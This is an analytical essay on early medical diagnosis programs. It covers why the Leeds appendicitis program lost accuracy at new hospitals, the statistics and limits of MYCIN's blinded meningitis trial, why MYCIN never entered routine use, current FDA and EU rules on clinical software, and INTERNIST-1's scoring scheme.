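Liu and colleagues quote figures that show how this could happen. In a worldwide sample of hospital admissions, 2,895 people had appendicitis and 3,507 had non-specific pain, so the odds of appendicitis over non-specific pain were 0.83 to 1. Among patients admitted through British emergency departments, 187 had appendicitis and 532 had non-specific pain, so the odds were 0.35 to 1. If a patient's findings are twice as common with appendicitis as with non-specific pain, a program that starts from the worldwide odds gets 1.65 to 1 and ranks appendicitis first. For the same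 patient, a program that starts from the British odds gets 0.70 to 1 and ranks non-specific pain first.

Disease rates probably don't explain most of the fall, though. A prior that is too high has much the same effect as a lower cut-off for a positive result. That can leave the diagnostic odds ratio about the same, but the ratio fell sharply at new sites. Liu and colleagues found no link between a tool's diagnostic odds ratio and the proportion of patients who had appendicitis.

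The patients also differed in how ill they were. The 1971 trial covered only admitted patients, whereas doctors at Whipps Cross sent most of theirs home. Some people also reach an emergency department in the first hours of a serious illness, before some of the signs a program could use have appeared. Early in appendicitis, for example, the only symptom is often a pain that moves from around the navel to the lower right of the abdomen.

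The doctors who first examined patients in the 1986 study were more junior than the registrars in the 1971 trial. Adams and colleagues gave this as the reason their results were closer to those from two other district hospitals, Airedale and Bangour, than to those of the original studies.

An invented example shows how much careless recording can mislead the program. Suppose a certain kind of tenderness is present in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others. Because the sign is four times as common in patients with the disease, the program multiplies the odds of appendicitis by 4 whenever a doctor reports it. Now suppose an inexperienced doctor gets this sign wrong in a quarter of patients, sometimes missing it and sometimes imagining it. The doctor will report it in 65% of patients with appendicitis and 35% of the others. A report of tenderness is now weaker evidence and should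 multiply the odds by less than 2, but the program still multiplies them by 4.

None of these studies measured how much each cause contributed. Liu and colleagues suggested two more causes, which concern the tests more than the hospitals. Developers may be less objective about their own tools, and a tool tuned to one set of patients tends to look better on those patients than on others.

### Which hospitals kept it

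In the 1986 study, 94% of the 76 doctors who answered a survey thought that the program should be more widely available, perhaps with changes. But 30% found it time-consuming when they were busy, even though research assistants, rather than the doctors, had entered the findings in about 40% of the cases that went through the computer.

Enthusiasm for these programs could fade quickly. At Winchester, one of the eight hospitals, doctors at first used the program for 64% of patients, and later for 10%. In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England began trials of a system for diagnosing abdominal pain, and after 12 months only two still used it routinely. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed chief executives, consultants and clerical staff to find out why. The three main obstacles they identified were a lack of support from consultants,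 the negative attitude of junior doctors and too little clerical help. In 1989, Sutton wrote that computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain was little used, 15 years after it had promised so much.

Speed probably also mattered. At Whipps Cross, the form took about three minutes and the computer took five, and doctors said they skipped the computer when they were overworked or the diagnosis was easy. Liu and colleagues describe another Bayesian program for abdominal pain, which emergency doctors first reached through a telephone link to a mainframe. It took six minutes, and they used it for 15% of patients. After its developers moved it to a personal computer, it took two minutes and use rose to 44%, although the second figure comes from different doctors nine years later.

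Where hospitals did use the Leeds program, there were signs of benefit beyond diagnosis. At the three main sites with the computer in the emergency department, the share of patients admitted fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. Among people with non-specific pain, few of whom needed a bed, it fell from 40.9% to 26.3%. Sending more people home would be dangerous if some of them were seriously ill, but serious management errors became rarer across the whole study. The Whipps Cross results suggest that much of the benefit came from the forms and feedback.

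Airedale, a district hospital in Yorkshire, used the program for twelve years, so low uptake elsewhere doesn't mean it was unworkable in a busy hospital. By 1991 its developers were also trying computer-based lessons for inexperienced doctors, who wouldn't have to consult them while a patient was waiting. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared these lessons with the forms and the live advice.

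## MYCIN's blinded trial against infectious disease specialists

The Leeds team could often check a diagnosis against what surgeons found when they operated. MYCIN's builders had no such check on their program's choice of antibiotics, so in three studies during the 1970s they relied on specialists' opinions. In the third, outside experts rated MYCIN's prescriptions higher than those of any of nine human prescribers. Reiter (2024), who was an undergraduate around then, recalls that the finding was well publicized and writes that the program was "shown to outperform doctors" at recommending some types of drug treatment.

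The trial is good evidence that MYCIN could match Stanford's specialists on ten difficult cases, but it provides little evidence on whether the program was better than they were.

### From findings to drugs

MYCIN's rules formed chains from a patient's findings to the likely organisms and then to drugs. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that the team chose this design partly because its medical collaborators could follow a chain of rules and criticize it.

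The 1975 rules that Shortliffe published show how such a chain could run. An organism found in a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, and an organism associated with significant disease needs treatment. If other rules identify the organism as *Bacteroides*, another rule lists five candidate drugs with a number for each: 0.99 for clindamycin and chloramphenicol, 0.57 for erythromycin, 0.28 for tetracycline and 0.27 for carbenicillin. But if the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, a further rule excludes clindamycin and erythromycin, leaving chloramphenicol as the leading candidate. That rule presumably exists because too little of either excluded drug reaches the fluid around the brain.

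MYCIN generally did not apply a rule if any of its conditions had a certainty factor of 0.2 or less, so a very weak suspicion usually did not lead to a prescription.

Meningitis made the early steps harder. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to infer the likely organisms from evidence such as the patient's age, spinal fluid and history of the illness. In one of the trial's cases, the patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before coming to hospital, which was a subtle clue to tuberculosis. In another, purple patches on the skin pointed to meningococcal infection. Even if the examining doctor had overlooked the patches, the program would have recommended treatment for that infection based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

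### Two studies in which the judges knew

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, and its medical collaborators were increasingly impressed. The team wanted better evidence than anecdotes, so Shortliffe asked five infectious disease specialists and trainees at Stanford to review the program's advice in 15 cases. Each ran one case through MYCIN and read printouts of the other 14. Their approval rating was just under 75%.

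MYCIN's builders found this result encouraging but hard to interpret. They had wanted a majority of experts to approve of the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients, but they did not know what score a human specialist would get. The judges knew they were assessing a computer, and some evidence suggested that they held it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. The judges also worked where the program had been built. Prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region, so critics wanted to know what specialists elsewhere would think.

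In the mid-1970s the team tried again with ten judges, five of them from other centers. This time the judges read copies of 15 patients' charts, up to the point where someone had to choose a treatment. The team paid them a small fee to speed up the reviews, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. MYCIN's rules for bacteremia had improved considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%.

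The judges still knew that the advice came from a computer. One objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and that a doctor would have to see the patient to judge that. That may be true, but it also applies to any specialist who advises from a chart.

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that MYCIN's builders began to wonder whether 75% was close to the highest score anyone could get, given how much specialists disagreed. The only way to find out was to have judges score both people and the program without knowing which was which.

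### The meningitis trial

Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported the third study in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. An edited version, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, later appeared in a book about the project.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten diagnostically challenging patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The ten had to include at least one case each of viral, tuberculous, fungal and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. The team summarized each case in detail up to the start of treatment, ran MYCIN unmodified on the summaries, and gave the same summaries to the doctors.

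Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty took part, along with a senior fellow in the specialty, a senior resident and a senior medical student. The resident and the student had just finished six weeks of training in infectious diseases. None of the eight had worked on MYCIN, and they could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment that the county hospital's doctors had given.

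Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The team listed the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that a computer had taken part. For each case, the judges were supposed to write down their own treatment first. They then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. With eight judges, ten cases and ten prescribers, there were 800 ratings. The table counts both "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" as approval.

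| Prescriber | Approving ratings (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
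| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%.

This was a much better design than the earlier two. Someone outside the project had picked the cases, everyone worked from the same information, and blinding kept any prejudice against computers out of the judges' ratings. Including a student also provided a check on those ratings. If the student had scored as well as the faculty, the ratings would have been useless as a measure of expertise, but the student's 30% suggests that the judges could tell a beginner's prescriptions from a specialist's.

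The human scores also showed that the original 90% target was unrealistic, since no faculty member satisfied a majority of the judges in more than five of the ten cases. (*The Problem of Evaluation* says that the faculty received at best a 70–80% rating, which doesn't match the published results.) Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, warned against a "superhuman human" fallacy. Insisting on 90% would have been a good example, since it would have held MYCIN to a standard that none of the specialists met.

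Hiding the computer's identity did not clearly help MYCIN. Most judges approved of its treatment in 70% of cases, slightly below the 75% in the earlier evaluation, when judges knew they were rating a computer. The blinded trial covered a different disease and used deliberately hard cases, which may have lowered the score. The earlier judges may therefore still have been biased against the computer, but the scores alone are not evidence of it.

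### How much the lead was worth

MYCIN's lead over the best-rated faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Even if all 80 ratings had been independent, a score of 65% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 80), twice the lead. The ratings weren't independent, because eight judges rated each prescription. If the judges had always agreed, the 80 ratings would have contained no more information than ten, and the standard error would have been about 15 points.

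The real uncertainty was somewhere in between. Because everyone treated the same patients, the comparison between prescribers is a little more reliable than these figures suggest. But replacing one patient with another could have changed a prescriber's score by up to 10 points, four times MYCIN's lead.

Yu and colleagues reported a statistically significant result (p < 0.01) from an F test of whether all ten prescribers could have had the same underlying rating. This does not prove that MYCIN outperformed the others, because with a student at 30% and several specialists around 60%, equal ratings were unlikely whatever MYCIN scored.

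The team used Tukey's follow-up test to find which prescribers' scores differed significantly. A rough calculation from the published scores and the F value (3.29) suggests that two prescribers had to be about 28 points apart to differ significantly. MYCIN scored 35 points above the student but only 22.5 above the lowest-rated faculty member, so the student is the only prescriber it reliably beat.

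The test's degrees of freedom, 9 and 70, imply that the team compared each judge's total for each prescriber. The test therefore accounts for chance differences between judges, but not for the possibility that other patients might have suited different prescribers.

On the other two measures, MYCIN tied for first place. The treatment the patients had actually received also won majority approval in seven cases. The county hospital's doctors achieved this by prescribing broadly, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more narrowly, which reduces side effects and the risk of a second infection.

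MYCIN also lost approval because it prescribed narrowly. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority, it recommended penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs. Penicillin would have worked against the organism each time, but a doctor who doesn't yet know the organism has good reason to want a margin for error. In one of the three cases the judges split four to four, so if one judge had switched sides, MYCIN would have come out ahead on this measure as well.

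Like MYCIN, four other prescribers never missed a treatable organism. The remaining five missed seven between them, and five of those misses were in the same patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. All five prescribers must therefore have missed the tuberculosis, and the student must have made the other two mistakes. Without that patient, only the student would have missed any treatable organisms.

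This measure also ranks the faculty differently. The two highest-rated faculty members both missed the tuberculosis, while the lowest-rated one covered every organism. Covering the organism doesn't by itself make a prescription good, since a doctor could do it by giving every patient five drugs. But with ten cases, the choice of measure affects who ranks highest.

Some retellings also get the numbers wrong. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a teaching page, gives MYCIN 65 points out of 80, which would be 81%. MYCIN's actual score was 65%.

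### How often the judges agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reexamined the 800 ratings to see how consistent the judges had been. *The Problem of Evaluation* includes the results.

On average, two judges agreed about whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Two people approving at random at the judges' overall rate of 53.5% would agree about 50% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than two-thirds of the judges agreed on a verdict.

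Letsinger looked for a pattern in the disagreement that the team could correct for, but didn't find one. Neither a few awkward cases or eccentric prescribers nor differences in the judges' leniency explained it. There were slight signs of rival schools of thought among the judges, but they didn't explain much of the disagreement.

Thirty-seven ratings were inconsistent. In 15, a judge rejected a treatment identical to the one they had just recommended, and in 22, a judge rated identical treatments differently. Many of these judges had probably considered doses, which they weren't supposed to do. The inconsistent ratings average almost four per prescriber, nearly twice the number of ratings that separated MYCIN from the best-rated faculty member.

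So much disagreement pulls everyone's score toward the middle. If the judges had split evenly over every prescription, a brilliant specialist and a poor one would both have scored 50%. MYCIN's 65% therefore doesn't mean that a third of its prescriptions were bad. The disagreement also weakens the claim that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, because the scores could miss a real difference, whether MYCIN was better or worse.

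Letsinger also scored each judge's own treatment choices, using the other seven judges' ratings. The ten prescribers had recommended only about four different treatments per case, so most of the judges' choices (71 of 80) matched a treatment that the other judges had already rated. The judges averaged 70%, and four of the eight scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN. The other four scored between the top-rated and eighth-rated prescribers.

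By this measure, MYCIN's score was superhuman compared with Stanford's faculty but not with the panel that judged it. The comparison may overstate the judges' performance, though, because they could have turned the page and read the ten prescriptions before settling on a treatment. The builders suspected that the list had jogged some memories. The Stanford doctors had no such list, and three of them were distinguished enough to have qualified for the panel. Leaving out the nine choices that matched nobody else's probably also raised the judges' scores, since an unusual treatment is less likely to win approval.

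### Ten hard cases

Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the main limitation of their study. They could not easily have used more, because each judge already had to study ten complicated histories and rate 100 prescriptions. With the simpler forms, however, the results came back in less than half the time the previous study took.

They also defended their choice of difficult patients, arguing that consecutive or random admissions might have covered only a narrow range of meningitis and would not have fully tested either MYCIN or the doctors. This seems reasonable, since the trial had room for only ten patients. If nine had been routine, almost everyone would probably have prescribed similar drugs for them, and the result would have depended on the tenth. The team likewise thought the judges would have agreed more about routine cases.

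MYCIN's 65% rating doesn't estimate how well it would have done with the next ten patients to arrive at the hospital. The 1971 Leeds result at least came from ordinary work on one surgical unit.

Requiring tuberculous and fungal cases may also have favored the program. Yu and colleagues attributed its performance partly to the program never overlooking a rare disease and partly to its up-to-date knowledge base. In one case, the recommended treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialty journals. Both advantages matter more in a collection of unusual cases than in everyday practice. But unusual cases are the ones for which a doctor would want a specialist's advice, so they may be the right test for a program meant to stand in for a specialist.

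The patients came from a hospital affiliated with the university that had built MYCIN, so the trial was not an external validation, even though the judges came from all over the country. MYCIN's knowledge of meningitis also drew on hundreds of records from three hospitals that Yu and colleagues did not name. They said that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, but reported no comparison with doctors on those cases.

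The judges also saw only the prescriptions, so MYCIN could have received full marks for choosing the right drug after misidentifying the infection. Chandrasekaran argued that evaluators should examine a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer, partly to gauge how well its approach would extend to larger fields.

Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could help practicing doctors who had little experience with particular infections. The judges approved only 45% of the resident's prescriptions and 30% of the student's, so there was certainly room for improvement. But neither the resident nor the student saw MYCIN's advice, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have prescribed better with it. Routine use might have shown this, but MYCIN never reached that stage.

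## Why MYCIN never entered routine use

MYCIN's builders stopped active work on the program in late 1978, the year before their blinded trial was published. They kept it running on a research computer for demonstrations and student projects, but doctors never used it routinely to choose patients' drugs. The program had just matched Stanford's specialists in a formal test, so its builders probably stopped mainly for reasons other than the quality of its advice.

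The builders regarded such a test as an early stage in a long process. Their full list of nine steps, in *The Problem of Evaluation*, was:

1. Design the program and define its long-range goals.
2. Build a first version to show that the design is feasible.
3. Refine it with informal test cases and feedback from experts and users.
4. Formally test its performance.
5. Formally test whether its intended users accept it.
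6. Run it for an extended period in a trial setting.
7. Carry out follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that it can be widely distributed.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updating.

All three MYCIN evaluations, including the blinded trial, belong to step 4. Many systems never got past step 3. The only other program the builders gave as an example of step 4 was PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI International.

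They saw an advantage in taking the steps in order. If a program passes step 4 and doctors then reject it at step 5, its developers can assume that the advice is sound and look for other faults, such as the keyboard or the wording of the questions. But this assumes that the advice is as good when doctors use the program as it was in the test, which wasn't true of the Leeds program. A tired resident using MYCIN might have entered less information than the trial's careful case summaries contained, and gotten worse advice than the judges saw.

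### The cholera patient

A high score at step 4 is also weak evidence of how a program performs outside its field. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations. Such programs fail sharply on cases just outside that scope, often without warning.

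McCarthy described a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. Given this information, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. Cholera causes severe diarrhea, which kills by draining the body of water and salts, so the urgent treatment is to replace them.

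MYCIN could work out which drug would kill an organism, but not that the patient might die first. It held information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but had no concept of illness or death. Its builders could have added a rule about fluids for cholera, but that would have solved the problem only for cholera.

The blinded trial could not have revealed this problem because all ten patients had meningitis, which MYCIN had rules for. Adding a hundred more meningitis patients would have made the estimate of its score more precise, but would not have shown how MYCIN handled a disease it had no rules for, such as cholera.

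Even if the trial had included a cholera patient, the scoring might have hidden the failure. The judges assessed only the choice of drugs, and they might well have approved tetracycline, a standard antibiotic for cholera. To detect brittleness, investigators have to deliberately include cases from outside the program's field and check whether it warns the user or declines to answer, though they will still miss any kind of case that nobody thinks of.

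Some failures outside MYCIN's field are easier to notice. Doctors did not understand Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, until after the team had finished MYCIN. According to McCarthy, the program responded to new bacteria with the message "unrecognized response". That message is unhelpful but fairly safe, since the doctor knows to look elsewhere. The cholera recommendation was more dangerous because it looked like any other recommendation.

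McCarthy still thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limitations, and he expected a physician to know that the diarrhea needed treatment. He also asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their microcomputers. Some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable except experimentally, because it couldn't detect its own limitations.

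### Forty-three questions

MYCIN's builders attributed its lack of routine use to the effort each consultation required. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a June 1978 session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with suspected meningitis, whom Stanford had treated without the program's help. The user had to respond to 43 numbered prompts.

The first four of the user's 43 responses to MYCIN gave the patient's name, age, sex and race. Next came tables of laboratory cultures. For the one culture still in progress, the user typed where the sample came from, its number, the date of collection and whether anyone had examined it under a microscope. Another table was for current antibiotics, how the patient was taking them and when each was started. Six of the responses were just the word DONE, which closed a table or left it empty.

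The user then had to enter the date and time when signs of meningitis first appeared, the chest X-ray result, any risk factors for tuberculosis, and the cell count, protein and sugar in the spinal fluid. Other questions were about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, ear infections and whether the patient still had a spleen. The program then recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated from the patient's weight, and gave a second choice.

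Doctors using MYCIN couldn't volunteer information. In one consultation, the patient had serious burns, which made one dangerous bacterium, *Pseudomonas*, more likely, but the burns didn't come up until question 39. The builders had designed MYCIN to control the conversation largely so that it wouldn't have to interpret a doctor's free description of a patient. They later conceded that this was a poor choice from the user's point of view. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, wrote an addition that would accept a description at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

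*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why MYCIN's builders expected doctors to reject it. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN shared its computer with other research projects, and when the machine was busy it paused between questions. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. At Whipps Cross, doctors under pressure skipped even the Leeds program, which took only five minutes.

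The team considered connecting MYCIN to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources, and the research machine could not have offered reliable service anyway. Giving MYCIN its own computer was also unrealistic because it needed too much computing power, and the builders had little interest in rewriting it in another programming language unless they were sure people would use it.

MYCIN's developers also doubted that doctors wanted its advice. They had data showing that antibiotic prescribing needed improvement, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices.

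MYCIN also needed more knowledge about other infections just as two of its medical experts, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. Funding for this work was hard to get because the program was already large and competent. The builders had also found weaknesses in its design and preferred to address them in a new system. They wrote that they could have overlooked these problems, since MYCIN was fully operational and a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort. They didn't go ahead because they believed doctors wouldn't accept the program.

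That belief is plausible, but the team never tested it. MYCIN did not reach step 5, so nobody knows how many doctors would have spent half an hour at a terminal for a patient with a baffling infection. Some might have, since getting a specialist's opinion can take longer.

Any hospital that adopted MYCIN would have had to keep updating it. Within five years after the team stopped work, third-generation cephalosporins, a new group of antibiotics, had changed the treatment of several common infections. A 1978 test score would have been a poor guide to the quality of the unchanged program's advice in 1983.

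### What doctors said they wanted

In 1980 the Stanford group asked physicians to rate possible features of computer programs that give medical advice, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the answers of 146 doctors.

| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explains its decisions | 1.42 |
| Portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
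| Displays common sense | 0.75 |
| Takes little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never makes an error in treatment | −0.25 |
| Never makes an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

MYCIN did well by some of these standards. It could explain its reasoning, and the doctors didn't insist on perfect accuracy. Its main shortcoming was availability, the second most important of the 15 features in the survey.

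The doctors gave ease of use a low rating for importance, but they were rating imagined programs, and it's easy to underrate convenience before having to type in laboratory results on a busy ward. They also strongly rejected the idea that such programs would waste their time, which suggests that they weren't picturing an hour-long consultation. Their rating therefore may not conflict with the builders' belief that inconvenience would have kept doctors from using MYCIN.

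The survey sample probably also leaned towards enthusiasts. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had signed up for a two-day course on artificial intelligence in medicine. The other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford-affiliated physicians who received the questionnaire, most of whom didn't reply. Doctors in private practice, who might have benefited most from a program like MYCIN, had lower expectations than academics.

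### Two programs that reached clinics

The same research produced two programs that doctors did use. One of them, PUFF, was built with the EMYCIN software and interpreted breathing tests at a hospital in San Francisco. The laboratory had already made the measurements PUFF needed. The program drafted a report that someone would otherwise have written by hand, and a physician checked and signed it.

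ONCOCIN advised doctors on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. The Stanford group began designing it in July 1979 and introduced it in the university's cancer clinic in May 1981. They first studied how information moved through the clinic, then showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience and revised them until everyone was satisfied.

Doctors in the clinic already filled in a paper form at each visit, recording blood counts, side effects and drug doses. ONCOCIN replaced it with a similar form on a screen. Doctors used a 21-key pad to fill in the items in any order, and could leave most of them blank. The program worked out a treatment plan while they typed, so the plan was usually ready when they finished. They could accept or change it, and the computer then printed the notes for the patient's chart. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal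 per visit and needed only half an hour of training.

ONCOCIN's knowledge was also easier to maintain, because written treatment plans already specified most of what it needed, whereas MYCIN's knowledge of infections came largely from individual specialists. ONCOCIN was still in limited use, in one clinic at the university that built it, so its early success doesn't show that it would have spread. But PUFF and ONCOCIN both took over work that doctors already had to do, while MYCIN would have added to their work.

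### Did fear of lawsuits stop MYCIN?

MYCIN's builders don't list legal liability among the reasons it never entered routine use, although a common explanation is that nobody knew who would be liable if its advice harmed a patient. In McCarthy's summary, the experts he questioned worried about updates and the program's limitations. The doctors in the Stanford survey thought it slightly unlikely that computer advice would cause serious legal and ethical problems, although their answers varied widely. They did expect patients to blame the program for mistakes.

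ONCOCIN is better evidence against the liability explanation. Many of the same people introduced it at the same university less than three years after they shelved MYCIN, and it recommended chemotherapy, which is generally more toxic than antibiotics. If fear of lawsuits had been decisive for MYCIN, it should have been a serious obstacle for ONCOCIN too. The comparison is imperfect because ONCOCIN's advice mostly followed treatment plans the clinic had already adopted. Liability might also have become a problem for MYCIN later, since hospital lawyers would have had little reason to object before anyone proposed using it on patients.

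The legal question was real, even if it wasn't what kept MYCIN out of routine use. Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's builders, examined it with Kenneth Schaffner and Alan Meisel in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs in Clinical Medicine* (1985). They considered how negligence law and strict product liability might apply. A patient suing for negligence has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that a defect in a product caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. Much therefore depended on whether a court would treat a program as a product or as a service.

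If a doctor can understand the program's advice, check it and reject it before it reaches the patient, the program resembles a textbook or a colleague's opinion, and the doctor remains responsible for the decision. MYCIN suited this arrangement because a doctor could ask for the rules behind a recommendation and decide whether to accept them.

### Checking advice that is better than one's own

This arrangement works less well when the program is better than the doctor. Suppose a program picks the right drug for 90 of 100 patients and a doctor working alone picks it for 80. Both are right about 76 patients, only the program about 14, only the doctor about 4, and neither about 6.

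A doctor who always keeps their own judgment will be right 80 times and gain nothing from the program, while one who always follows the program will be right 90 times but isn't checking anything. To be right more than 90 times, the doctor must choose correctly for at least 15 of the 18 patients for whom only the doctor or only the program is right. That is hard because the doctor's first judgment was wrong for 14 of those 18.

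The doctor also faces legal risk either way. Following the program in one of the 4 cases where it is wrong and the doctor was right could look like a failure to exercise independent judgment. Overriding it in one of the other 14 could look like ignoring good advice, particularly if courts came to treat the program as the standard of care. Of the 15 statements about what such programs should do, the surveyed doctors most firmly rejected the one that would have made the programs the standard for acceptable practice, perhaps because they sensed this risk.

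Checking a program's advice can be worthwhile even if the program is better on average, because it may make mistakes that a person would easily spot. A doctor who knew less than MYCIN about antibiotics would still know that a cholera patient needs fluids. The doctor might also notice a mistyped laboratory result or a fact the program never requested. Human review therefore protects better against brittleness and bad data than against a subtly wrong choice within the program's field.

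### The law in December 2026

American law now takes into account whether doctors can check a program's advice. In 2016 Congress excluded some medical software from the definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals from instruments. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

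One of the FDA's examples is very close to MYCIN: a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such a program if it meets the other conditions and only one option is clinically appropriate. This is more permissive than the agency's 2022 guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that under that guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation.

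Software advising on meningitis, however, would probably not meet the fourth condition. Bacterial meningitis can kill within hours, and the FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which it says increases in urgent situations. Cooley objects that the only support the FDA cites for this concern is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Even so, a modern MYCIN might be regulated as a device when advising on meningitis, the disease in its most famous trial, but not when advising on a slow infection.

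The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing how they built and tested the software, whose data they used and what information is missing for the patient. This could help a doctor notice that a program has never been tested on similar patients, which was one of the problems when the Leeds program moved. It would help much less with a wrong recommendation that looks reasonable to anyone but a leading specialist.

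The guidance is non-binding, and it concerns which software the FDA regulates, not who pays when a patient is injured. The agency is also still working out its approach to generative AI, including the language models behind today's chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on physician training. Developers would first test a system on benchmarks and then confirm its performance clinically, so a good benchmark score alone would not be enough. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026).

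The European Union has dealt more directly with liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and, according to a European Parliament summary, extends the definition of a product to software. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to update their national laws. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) confirms that strict liability will cover stand-alone software and that the directive adds duties to disclose evidence in court. The law firm Reed Smith notes that companies will have to rebut new presumptions in favor of claimants.

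In the EU, this largely settles whether software is a product or a service. A patient harmed by a program like MYCIN could claim against its developer without proving carelessness, although the doctor might still be liable for negligence under national law. The patient would still have to prove that the program was defective, with the help of a presumption in some cases. That could be difficult if the program gave the patient the wrong drug but chose correctly more often than specialists do.

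## INTERNIST-1 and the published hard cases

INTERNIST-1 had to choose among more than 500 diseases, a broader job than MYCIN or the Leeds program had. In its main test, on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it made slightly fewer correct diagnoses than the hospital's own clinicians and far fewer than the experts who discussed the cases. Its builders concluded that it wasn't reliable enough for clinical use. Their test is still worth studying, partly because researchers now give language models cases from the same series, and partly because the builders explained exactly which cases they left out.

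### The 90-point lead

INTERNIST-1 converted its three ratings for each finding (evoking strength, frequency and import) to points as follows.

| Rating | Points added if the disease explains a finding (evoking strength) | Points subtracted if an expected finding is absent (frequency) | Points subtracted if the disease doesn't explain a finding (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
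| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

The points rise steeply, so a single finding that practically proves a disease is worth as much as 20 weak clues.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, itching, high cholesterol and a swollen knee, but no fever. The program compares two liver diseases, A and B, using ratings invented for this example.

| Finding | Disease A | Disease B |
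|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | +10 (evoking strength 2) | +10 (evoking strength 2) |
| Itching | +20 (evoking strength 3) | +4 (evoking strength 1) |
| High cholesterol | +10 (evoking strength 2) | −10 (unexplained, import 3) |
| Swollen knee | −10 (unexplained, import 3) | −10 (unexplained, import 3) |
| No fever | 0 (fever not expected) | −15 (frequency 4) |
| Total | 30 | −21 |

The program then checks whether A and B are competitors. A leaves only the knee unexplained, while B leaves the knee and the cholesterol. Adding B to A would explain nothing more, so the program treats them as competitors and tries to choose between them. Gout would explain the knee but none of the other findings. It isn't a competitor of A, because the patient could easily have both.

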